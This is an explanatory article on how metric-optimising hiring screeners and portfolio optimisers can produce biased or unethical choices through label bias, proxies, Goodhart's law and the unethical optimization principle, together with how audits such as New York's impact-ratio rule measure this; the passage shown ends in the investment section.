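# How AI systems that optimise metrics in hiring and finance produce biased or unethical results, and how audits detect it

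## How automated hiring and investment systems choose, and what counts as failure

Automated hiring and investment systems are computer programs that help choose among people or assets, usually by scoring each one and favouring higher scores. An employer might use one to decide which 50 of 2,000 applicants a recruiter will phone, or a fund manager might use one to decide how much to invest in each of 500 companies.

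Designers build most automated hiring and investment systems to maximise or minimise a quantity, called the objective, which they write as a formula. Anything the formula omits can influence the choice only by accident. A hiring formula may omit equal treatment of men and women, and an investment formula may omit whether a company sells cigarettes. Whether these omissions lead to biased or unethical choices depends on what data the system uses, what the formula rewards, and who acts on the result.

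### From past records to a shortlist

A screening system is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants before a person decides. The classic kind learns from past records. Its designers gather information about earlier applicants or employees, such as years of experience or words in a résumé, and call it *x*. To each person they attach a training label *y*, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict: 1 for "was hired", say, and 0 for "was not". The software then looks for a scoring function *s(x)*, with values between 0 and 1, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

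$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log s(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-s(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The sum shrinks as people with label 1 get scores near 1 and people with label 0 get scores near 0. The system scores each new applicant and either compares the score with a threshold, such as 0.7, or keeps the 50 applicants with the highest scores. The recruiter sees the applicants who pass.

The vendor pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play a set of assessment games. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which analyses 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022, pymetrics trained a model for each client. It labelled at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. The score therefore measured how much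 more an applicant played like the chosen employees than like the people in the random profiles. It did not measure how well the applicant would do the job, even if the two were often correlated.

*Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) distinguishes a system's decision from a candidate's actual qualification. Let *f(c, j)* equal 1 if the system advances candidate *c* for job *j*, and let *q(c, j)* equal 1 if the candidate is qualified. Ideally, *f* would always equal *q*. But employers have no record of *q*, and they can't even approximate it for the people they rejected, because they never saw how those people would have performed. Testing has the same problem. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) tested its system on 64 résumés of Python engineers, using an experienced recruiter's choices as the reference, and acknowledged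 that any bias in the recruiter's judgment carried over into the test.

Employers therefore work with proxies. A proxy can be a measurable substitute for something hard to measure, such as a résumé keyword used to estimate experience. These substitutes can fail badly. *Decision Traces* (2026), which covers the hiring of insurance agents, reports keywords that predicted in the wrong direction. A proxy can also be a feature that reveals a trait it does not name. For example, the name of a women's college reveals an applicant's sex, so deleting the "sex" column does not remove that information from the data. Amazon's recruiting tool reproduced the gender bias in its training data.

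The recruiter acts last, and how much their own judgment counts varies considerably. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, based partly on how much weight employers give its output. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. A tool that only screens résumés at an early stage can still need an audit.

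### From market data to a portfolio

A stock-recommendation system also starts from records: prices, company accounts, perhaps news reports. From these it predicts a return for each stock, and the training label is the return that the stock went on to earn over, say, the following month. It also estimates risk, meaning how much each stock's price swings and how far the stocks swing together. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best value of a formula, then turns these estimates into a portfolio. The textbook formula goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz in the 1950s:

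$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\mu_i-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\sigma_{ij}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the money in stock *i*, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is its predicted return above that of cash, *σ<sub>ij</sub>* measures how stocks *i* and *j* move together, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

Suppose two stocks move independently, each with a standard deviation (a typical yearly swing) of 20%. The system predicts 6% for the first and 4% for the second, and *λ* is 3. The optimiser puts 50% of the money into the first stock, 33% into the second, and leaves the rest in cash. The two-percentage-point difference in forecasts makes the first holding larger than the second by a sixth of the portfolio. Investors often compare such choices by risk-adjusted return, which is the expected gain divided by its variability. This is 0.3 for the first stock (6 divided by 20) and 0.2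 for the second.

The investment label is more complete than the hiring label because a fund can see the return of every listed stock, including those it did not buy, whereas an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The return is also very close to what most investors want, but it does not show how the company earned the money.

Investors who want a portfolio optimiser to account for ethics have to add that to its formula. Some refuse on ethical grounds to hold companies in certain industries, such as tobacco or certain weapons, which finance papers call sin stocks. In the formula, an exclusion is the constraint *w<sub>i</sub>* = 0 for every company *i* on the list, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the portfolio invested in that company. Other investors use ESG ratings, which are a provider's scores of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct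 or risk. A rating may reflect the harm a company does, or only the risk that regulation and lawsuits will hurt its profits, and providers often disagree about the same company. If the fund only requires a minimum average rating, the optimiser can still buy a poorly rated tobacco company and offset it with well-rated software firms.

### Language models given a prompt

A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that is trained on text and responds in text. An employer can give one a job description and a CV and ask for a score. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a model gives each CV a match score from 0 to 100, a rule converts the score into "fit" or "not fit", and the CVs for each job are then ranked by score. From the outside, this process looks much like the older pipeline.

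A language model that screens CVs works differently, because the employer need not supply past records or labels such as "was hired". The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Further training then rewards answers that human raters or automated graders prefer, which can include rewards for fairness or caution. This training sets part of the objective and the employer's prompt sets the rest, so no formula defines a good applicant. If the model scores a CV lower when it carries a woman's name, the cause might be the original text, the later training or the wording of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which.

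A language model asked to pick five stocks for a cautious retiree will produce a plausible list, but it won't calculate how the stocks move together unless someone has connected it to a program that does. It might also leave out tobacco companies without being asked to, or include them when the client would have objected. Hiring and investment systems that use language models are also easy to change. An employer can rewrite a prompt in a minute and a developer can replace the underlying model, so last year's test results may not apply to the current system.

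### Measuring unequal selection

The basic measure of unequal treatment in hiring is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. If 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 36%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72.

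That falls short of the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job-discrimination law, and three other federal bodies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024), meaning that a seemingly neutral practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate. The guidelines then treat the practice as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance.

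The word "generally" matters, because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. An ordinary test for comparing two proportions shows why:

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap at least this large if both groups had equal prospects |
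|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.72 | about 1 in 20 |
| 25 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 0.72 | about 1 in 6 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | about 1 in 40 |

The case that passes the four-fifths rule is the one that luck explains least well. Small groups cause the opposite problem, and one of the worked examples in New York's rule happens to illustrate it. Of 17 Native American women in the example, 7 advance, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Had one more advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. (The rule lets an auditor leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, which would cover these 17.)

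Many systems produce scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In its example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. This measure is reasonable if about half the applicants advance, but it can mislead if the employer interviews only the top 5%, where the ratio may be quite different.

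### Adverse impact and intent

A low impact ratio does not prove that an employer meant to discriminate. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, the courts' term for adverse impact. An employer who has software subtract points from women's scores commits disparate treatment, even if the final impact ratio is as high as 0.95. Requiring five years of unbroken employment may cause disparate impact on women even if the employer never considered sex. Adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a third kind of discrimination, as the National Law Review explains, and data can also serve as evidence of intent.

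The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma or a general intelligence test for jobs in which neither had much to do with performance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, sets out how such a claim now proceeds. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

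In the same opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel attacks the guidelines, arguing that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race and that the law should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. Designers of hiring software face a similar dilemma, since adjusting scores by race to raise an impact ratio may count as disparate treatment.

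The guidelines may not last much longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. Disparate impact itself is harder to remove because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that it remains law unless Congress amends the statute or the Supreme Court overrules its own decisions.

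### Misaligned with whose values?

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) divides this task into a technical part, which is how to get a system to pursue a given goal, and a normative part, which is what goal it should pursue and who has the right to decide.

If a client's mandate forbids tobacco and the system buys shares in a cigarette maker because the company is listed in a database under "consumer goods", everyone involved can agree that this is a technical failure. If the client asked only for high returns, the same purchase follows the client's instructions, and calling it a failure requires a moral premise that the client may not share.

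Gabriel and Ghazavi describe three common views of what a system should align with: a user's instructions, intentions or preferences. All three can be misinformed or unethical. For example, an employer may instruct a system to find people who resemble the current sales team, intend to find people who will sell, and privately prefer colleagues of the same background. The system could satisfy all three and still break anti-discrimination law. Gabriel and Ghazavi call this wider kind of failure "social value misalignment", meaning that the system does not meet requirements, such as fairness, that society places on it.

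Calling a system "misaligned" always requires saying whose values it fails to match. The standard might be anti-discrimination law, the employer's own aims, the client's investment mandate or public morality, and a system can meet one of these while failing another. People also disagree about what public morality requires. In December 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies used such data to hire and promote by race and sex, in some cases paying managers to hit diversity targets. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a senior House Democrat, has also accused the agency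 of undermining equal opportunity by abandoning disparate-impact cases. The two sides would disagree about whether a system that raised the share of women on a shortlist to meet a target was correcting discrimination or practising it.

Investors disagree similarly about industries. Tobacco is on many exclusion lists, but defence is contested. Many European funds with ethical policies avoided arms makers until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Since then, several fund managers have relaxed their bans, arguing that democracies need to defend themselves, while others have kept them. A fund's optimiser could therefore have breached the fund's policy by buying shares in a missile maker in 2021, but complied with it by making the same purchase in 2025.

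## Mathematical arguments: why a hiring objective can narrow who is selected

A hiring formula that doesn't use sex or race can still fill a shortlist mostly from one group. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have described several ways this happens, and the five below can each occur without the others. Each one mathematically narrows who is selected if its assumptions hold, but checking whether they hold for a particular employer requires data.

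### A label that records past decisions

Given enough data, the score that minimises a classic screening system's objective is the share of past applicants with the same features *x* who had label 1. If the label is "was hired", a perfectly accurate model gives the chance that past managers would have hired the person. The score therefore reflects the managers' prejudices as well as their good judgment, and training on more data only makes it reproduce both more accurately.

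This is a case of label bias, in which the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome that matters. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a medical example, a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Even if the model predicts diagnoses well, it underestimates how common the disease is, and the error is worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

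An invented example shows how much depends on the label. Men and women are equally able, and ability follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The manager judges ability correctly in interviews, but hires men from 1 standard deviation above average and women only from 1.5. Anyone above 1.25 would perform well, which is 10.6% of each sex. The employer's records contain each applicant's sex and nothing else that bears on ability. Three plausible labels then produce three different models:

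| What the model learns to predict | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|
| "Was hired", among all applicants | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| "Performs well", among those hired | 67% | 100% |
| "Performs well", counting everyone rejected as a failure | 10.6% | 6.7% |

In the middle row, the model favours women because the women in the data had to meet a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved general versions of all three results. They call the middle one "bias reversal", because the more prejudiced the manager was against a group, the more the model favours that group. Their proof assumes that the manager applied a stricter threshold to one group, knew things about applicants that the data omit, and recorded performance without prejudice.

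Other kinds of prejudice can have the opposite effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interviewed below average. A model trained on the performance of this manager's staff will underrate women, as will a model trained on performance ratings from a biased supervisor.

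"Bias in, bias out" is therefore a theorem when the label is "was hired", but it does not hold for every label. The theorem matters in practice because developers of hiring software commonly use the human decision as the label, as Rambachan and Roth note. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a theoretical analysis, finds that a firm earns more from the reversed model if the original manager was mildly prejudiced, and more from the model that copies the manager if the prejudice was severe. This is presumably because a severely prejudiced manager hires only exceptional people from the group, so the reversed model overestimates the group's other applicants.

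### Goodhart's law and harder selection

Goodhart's law concerns a measure that works well until people select on it, unlike a biased label, which is wrong from the start. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the more general claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

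Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, turn this adage into mathematics. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error, and ask what happens to *G* among cases where *M* exceeds an ever higher threshold *m*. If goal and error are both normal, with variances *a* and *b* (*a* being the larger) and covariance *c*, then for large *m*

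$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

In hiring, *M* could be a résumé score and *G* the applicant's ability. If ability has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5 and is unrelated to ability, the fraction is 2/3. Applicants who score 3 points above average are about 2 points above average in ability, and the other point is error. Stricter selection still finds better people, but the score becomes less and less useful for telling the finalists apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

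El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure can become useless or even harmful if its error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. A résumé scorer might have such errors if a few applicants paste the whole job advertisement into their CVs. As selection becomes stricter, the top scorers end up no better than average if the large errors are unrelated to ability, and worse than average if the largest errors go to the least able applicants.

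The effect described by Goodhart's law narrows selection by sex or race only if the score's errors favour one group, for instance because the score overrates CVs that resemble those of past employees. Even in the benign example, error accounts for a third of the top scorers' lead, so people whom the errors favour will be over-represented at the top. Theory alone can't identify those people, so an employer has to measure whom the errors favour.

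### Proxies that survive deletion

Employers often respond to a biased label by deleting sex or race from the data. The model then has to give one score to everyone with the same remaining features *x*. With "was hired" as the label, that score is a weighted average:

$$s(x)=P(\text{woman}\mid x)\,h_w(x)+P(\text{man}\mid x)\,h_m(x)$$

Here *h<sub>w</sub>* and *h<sub>m</sub>* are the rates at which the employer used to hire women and men with features *x*. If *x* reveals the applicant's sex, as the name of a women's college does, one of the weights is close to 1 and the deletion changes almost nothing.

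Even a weak proxy can matter. With the hiring rates above, 15.9% for men and 6.7% for women, suppose that 40% of women and 2% of men mention netball on their CVs. Of the applicants who mention it, 95% are women, and the blind model scores them at 7.1%. It scores everyone else at 12.4%. The deletion has therefore cut the average gap between men's and women's scores from 9 percentage points to about 2. But if the employer calls everyone who scores above 10%, it calls 98% of men and 60% of women, an impact ratio of 0.61. Real CVs contain dozens of such clues, such as the word "women's", which lowered scores in Amazon's recruiting tool.

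This mechanism would stop if the remaining features carried no information about the group, which is hard to arrange with a full CV. It would also stop if the label did not disadvantage the group in the first place, because a proxy would then do no harm. Rambachan and Roth point out that if the remaining features reveal race perfectly, a blind model shows bias reversal under the same conditions as one that uses race openly. If they reveal it only partly, the effect can be in either direction.

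Deleting the race column can also remove the means of correcting a bias. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, teachers give pupils of one race weaker recommendation letters than they deserve. Only a model with access to race can adjust for the fact that these pupils get better college grades than their letters suggest. But an employer who adjusted for race in this way might face a claim of disparate treatment.

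Giving a model more features does not always help either. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a condition for leaving a feature out: after accounting for the other features, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. In hiring, an unbroken employment record might meet this condition if, among people with the same skills and experience, managers preferred those who had one but those people did slightly worse work. Checking this requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which employers mostly lack.

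Missing information can also narrow selection. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there. In the United States, minority students more often attend weaker schools, so the model gives them all low scores and cannot identify those who excelled.

### Small gaps and high cut-offs

The fourth mechanism needs no prejudice in the data. It needs only two groups whose average scores differ a little and an employer who takes only the top. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and one group's average is *d* standard deviations lower, then a cut-off *t* standard deviations above the higher group's mean gives

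$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{1-\Phi(t+d)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. For a gap of 0.3, which would be hard to notice in a plot of the two groups' scores:

| Cut-off above the higher group's mean | Higher-scoring group selected | Lower-scoring group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |
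| 2 standard deviations | 2.28% | 1.07% | 0.47 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 0.048% | 0.36 |

The ratio falls because a normal curve drops proportionally faster towards its end, so the same small shift removes a larger share of the people still above the cutoff. Personnel psychologists have known this for decades. *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* tabulates the ratio for a range of gaps and selection rates. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, which outlines a 1994 article by Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk, reports that a gap of 0.25 standard deviations is enough to break the four-fifths rule when the employer selects half of the majority group. By the formula above, a gap of about 0.12 is enough at a selection rate of 10%, and about 0.08 at 1%. The same scoring software can therefore pass the rule at one employer and fail it at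 another that selects a smaller share of applicants.

These results depend on the shape of the score distributions. If scores thin out exponentially instead, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations gives a ratio of about 0.74 wherever in the tail the cut-off lies. Spread also matters, and it can outweigh a difference in averages. If two groups have the same mean but one has a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, a cut-off at the mean selects them at equal rates, while a cut-off at 2 gives the less spread-out group an impact ratio of 0.27. If a group's average is 0.3 lower but its standard deviation is 1.2, its ratio is 0.80 at the other group's mean and 1.21 at a cut-off of 2, where its members are more likely to be selected.

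Differences in the spread of scores can come from the scoring system rather than the people. If a system has little information about a group, it tends to place all the group's members near the average. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict get less extreme scores, and so are likely to be under-represented among the top scorers. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves that when an employer ignores group membership and selects fewer than half of all candidates, the group with less varied quality estimates is selected at a lower rate. The reverse is true when the employer selects more than half.

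Applicants may also adjust their effort to their chances of being selected. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) models candidates who choose how much effort to make, expecting selectors to undervalue their group. In simulations where selectors took 10% of candidates and valued the disadvantaged group at no more than 85% of the other, the disadvantaged group's representation was at most 0.2 times the other's. This effect is far larger than the normal curves produce alone, but it depends on assumptions about how people behave.

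### Learning only about people already hired

A system that has little data about a group could collect more. Most screening systems never do so deliberately, because they always pick the applicants with the highest estimated quality and then learn only from the results of those picks. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compare this with an alternative that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

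$$\text{score}_i=\hat q_i+\alpha\,b_i$$

Here *q̂<sub>i</sub>* is the applicant's estimated quality. The bonus *b<sub>i</sub>* is larger the more the applicant's features differ from those in the existing data, and *α* reflects how much exploration the employer wants. Li and colleagues use *α* = 1.96, which makes the score the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval. This upper-confidence-bound method judges each applicant by the most optimistic estimate that is reasonably consistent with the data.

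In a simplified version, an employer has ten interview slots per round and gives them all to group A or group B. Past interviews led to a hire in 30 of 100 cases for A and 1 of 4 for B. Each group's score is its success rate $\hat q$ plus a bonus of 1.96 times the standard error of that rate, $\sqrt{\hat q(1-\hat q)/n}$, where *n* is the number of past interviews. Group A's score is 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 and stays there as long as A gets no new interviews.

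| Round | B's record so far | B's estimate | B's bonus | B's score | Slots go to | Hires from the 10 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.67 | B | 3 |
| 2 | 4 of 14 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.52 | B | 4 |
| 3 | 8 of 24 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | B | |

By the third round, B's estimate is higher than A's even without the bonus. An employer who relied on estimates alone would have compared 0.30 with 0.25 in the first round and kept choosing A for as long as A's success rate held up. B's estimate of 0.25 was based on four interviews, and the employer would have gathered no new data to correct it. If B had really been weaker, with no hires from the first ten interviews, its score would have dropped to 0.21 and the slots would have gone back to A after one round.

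*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) models *N* firms that hire one worker each, one firm after another, and share what they learn. The two groups of candidates are equally skilled and no firm is prejudiced, but the firms estimate skill separately for each group. The paper proves that firms eventually correct an underestimate of the minority group's skill if one candidate from each group applies every time and candidates vary enough. Sooner or later the majority candidate is poor, so a firm hires the minority candidate and the estimate improves. The total loss from bad choices then grows only about as fast as √*N*, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero as *N* increases.

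This changes when majority candidates outnumber minority candidates. With one minority candidate per vacancy and more than log<sub>2</sub> *N* majority candidates (about ten, for 1,000 firms), there is nearly always at least one good majority candidate. Komiyama and Noda show that an unlucky early estimate can then exclude the minority permanently, with a probability that hardly falls as *N* grows. The total loss grows roughly in proportion to *N*. Adding an uncertainty bonus brings it back to about √*N*, but firms would not explore in this way voluntarily, because later firms get most of the benefit. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy that ends once the firms have enough data.

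Li and colleagues describe several limits of exploration. It adds little if the training data are already rich and the link between features and quality is stable. The bonus rewards any unusual feature, so it may go to a white applicant with an odd career as readily as to someone from a rarely hired group. It also shrinks as data accumulate, and if a rarely hired group does perform worse, the gain in diversity shrinks too. When they simulated the method on one company's past applications, it chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for interview. However, they measured quality by whether the company hired the person, and if interviewers are prejudiced, exploration will only measure their prejudice more precisely.

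### Fairness criteria that conflict

Suppose an employer fixes all of this and asks only that the system be equally accurate for everyone. "Equally accurate" has several meanings, and they conflict whenever the base rate (the share of applicants who are qualified) differs between groups.

Call the base rate *p*. Precision (PPV) is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. The miss rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it advances. Out of *n* applicants, *pn* are qualified and the system advances *pn*(1 − FNR) of them. For every qualified person it advances, it also advances (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Dividing their number by the (1 − *p*)*n* unqualified applicants gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived for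 scores that predict reoffending:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates depend only on the base rate, *p*. Suppose each group has 2,000 applicants, with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 25%. In a group with a base rate of 40%, 600 of the 800 qualified people advance, as do 150 of the 1,200 unqualified people, so the false-positive rate is 12.5%. In a group with a base rate of 20%, 300 of the 400 qualified people advance, as do 75 of the 1,600 unqualified people, so the rate is 4.7%. An unqualified person from the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from the second. The selection rates are 37.5% and 18.75%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, the same as the ratio of the base rates.

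Each of the options Chouldechova lists has a drawback. The employer could keep precision equal and lower the first group's false-positive rate to 4.7%, but would then have to reject 72% of that group's qualified members. Or the employer could give both groups a false-positive rate of 12.5% and a false-negative rate of 25%. Precision in the second group would then fall to 60%, and a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to trust its members' scores less. Chouldechova thinks accepting unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases.

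A related theorem covers scores without a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. Scores should match actual rates in each group, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, for example. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and that even approximate versions require something close to one of these cases.

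The theorems are certain, but the base rates come from data that label bias can distort. If managers' past decisions define who counts as "qualified", some or all of the gap between 40% and 20% may come from prejudice. Chouldechova raises the same worry about crime, where the data record who was caught, not everyone who offended. An employer who cites the conflict to excuse unequal results should first show that the difference in base rates is real.

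### The case for a well-chosen objective

None of these arguments shows that people choose more fairly than algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues, in their 2019 article on discrimination law, argue that algorithms can be fairer than managers and easier to hold to account. A manager may lie about why they rejected a candidate, or may not know. An investigator can change one feature in a screening system's input, such as the name on a CV, and see whether the decision changes, but can't rerun a past interview in the same way.

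Kleinberg and colleagues argue that reading a system's code will not reveal what it does, so an investigator has to run it and should also examine how the developers built it. They distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from data. They show that any discrimination in the screener comes from three human choices: the outcome to predict, the inputs, and the training procedure, including the past cases it uses. If a developer deliberately trained a poor model to hurt one group, an outsider with the same data could train a better one and expose the difference.

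They also give reasons to expect better results. An algorithm has no wish to discriminate and no hidden motive, and changing its objective changes whom it selects. A police force that trains a system to predict arrests will recruit officers who make arrests, but if it wants officers who get on with local people, it can choose a different outcome for the system to predict. Outside hiring, they cite an analysis of bail decisions in New York, which estimated that an algorithm could in principle cut the number of people jailed before trial by 42% with no increase in crime. Most of those released would be Black or Hispanic.

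This is a strong reply to the claim that optimisation itself discriminates, but a weaker defence of the systems employers actually buy. The benefits depend on someone storing the training data, stating the objective and letting outsiders test both, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the law would have to require this. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their framework also assumes a fixed screener, trained on a fixed dataset for a stated outcome. An employer who prompts a language model to screen candidates has no such dataset or outcome to give an investigator, but the investigator can still test the model by changing the name on a CV and running it again.

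## Mathematical arguments: why a return objective can favour unethical investments

A portfolio optimiser whose formula contains only return and risk can choose investments that the client or the public would object to. This can happen even though its training label, a stock's past return, records what shareholders earned and so does not carry a manager's prejudice. If unethical options tend to look slightly more profitable, a search through many options will select them far more often than chance would. And if enough investors refuse to own an industry, its shares may become cheap, which makes them attractive to an optimiser that has no information about why.

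### The unethical optimization principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues argue in *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (2019) that an AI that maximises risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective allows sufficiently for the risk of doing so. Their example is a system that sets insurance prices and might learn to charge more to customers who rarely shop around. Co-author Robert MacKay says in Axios' *Rooting out AI bias* (2020) that if such an advantage exists, "it is quite likely the machine learning is going to find it".

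The paper defines "unethical" economically. A strategy *s* is unethical if people might later penalise it through fines, compensation claims or boycotts, at an expected cost *C(s)* above zero. The system doesn't know this cost. It sees only an apparent return *A(s)*, which differs from the true return *T(s)*:

$$T(s)=A(s)-C(s)+Q(s)$$

Here *Q(s)* covers all other forecasting errors. Suppose that ethical and unethical strategies have the same average return once the penalties arrive, and that the other errors are alike for both. The unethical strategies must then appear to return more beforehand, by the average size of the penalty. If penalties vary between strategies, the apparent returns of unethical strategies will also be more spread out.

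Let *η* be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and *p<sub>U</sub>* the probability that the one with the highest apparent return is unethical. The unethical odds ratio compares the odds of choosing an unethical strategy by optimising with the odds of choosing one at random:

$$\Upsilon=\frac{p_U}{1-p_U}\div\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A ratio of 1 means that optimising is no worse than drawing a strategy from a hat. Suppose that 1% of strategies are unethical, that apparent returns follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the unethical strategies average one standard deviation better:

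| Strategies compared | Chance that the best-looking one is unethical | Unethical odds ratio (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 17 |
| 1 million | 48% | 90 |
| 1 billion | 77% | 340 |

The reason is the same as for high cut-offs in hiring. With these two curves, an unethical strategy is *e*<sup>*r* − 1/2</sup> times as likely as an ethical one to have an apparent return *r* standard deviations above the ethical average. This ratio is 12 at *r* = 3 and 90 at *r* = 5, and a longer search selects a strategy with a higher *r*.

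Beale and colleagues prove that with normal returns *p<sub>U</sub>* tends to 1 as the number of strategies grows. This happens however small *η* is, provided it stays fixed and unethical strategies have some advantage in average or spread. The result changes if returns have fat tails, another name for heavy tails. For a standard family of fat-tailed distributions, the odds ratio has a finite limit:

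$$\Upsilon\to(1+\gamma)^{\nu}$$

Here *γ* is the extra spread of unethical returns (0.5 if they vary 50% more), and *ν* measures how thin the tail is. The ratio no longer depends on the average advantage, because one more standard deviation hardly matters when the winning return comes from far out in the tail. With *ν* = 7, the ratio is about 1.4 if unethical returns vary 5% more and 17 if they vary 50% more, so a 1% share of unethical strategies becomes a 1.4% or 15% chance of choosing one. With a fatter tail, *ν* = 3, the 15% chance falls to about 3%. Exponential tails are an intermediate case, where an average advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 2.7 however long the search.

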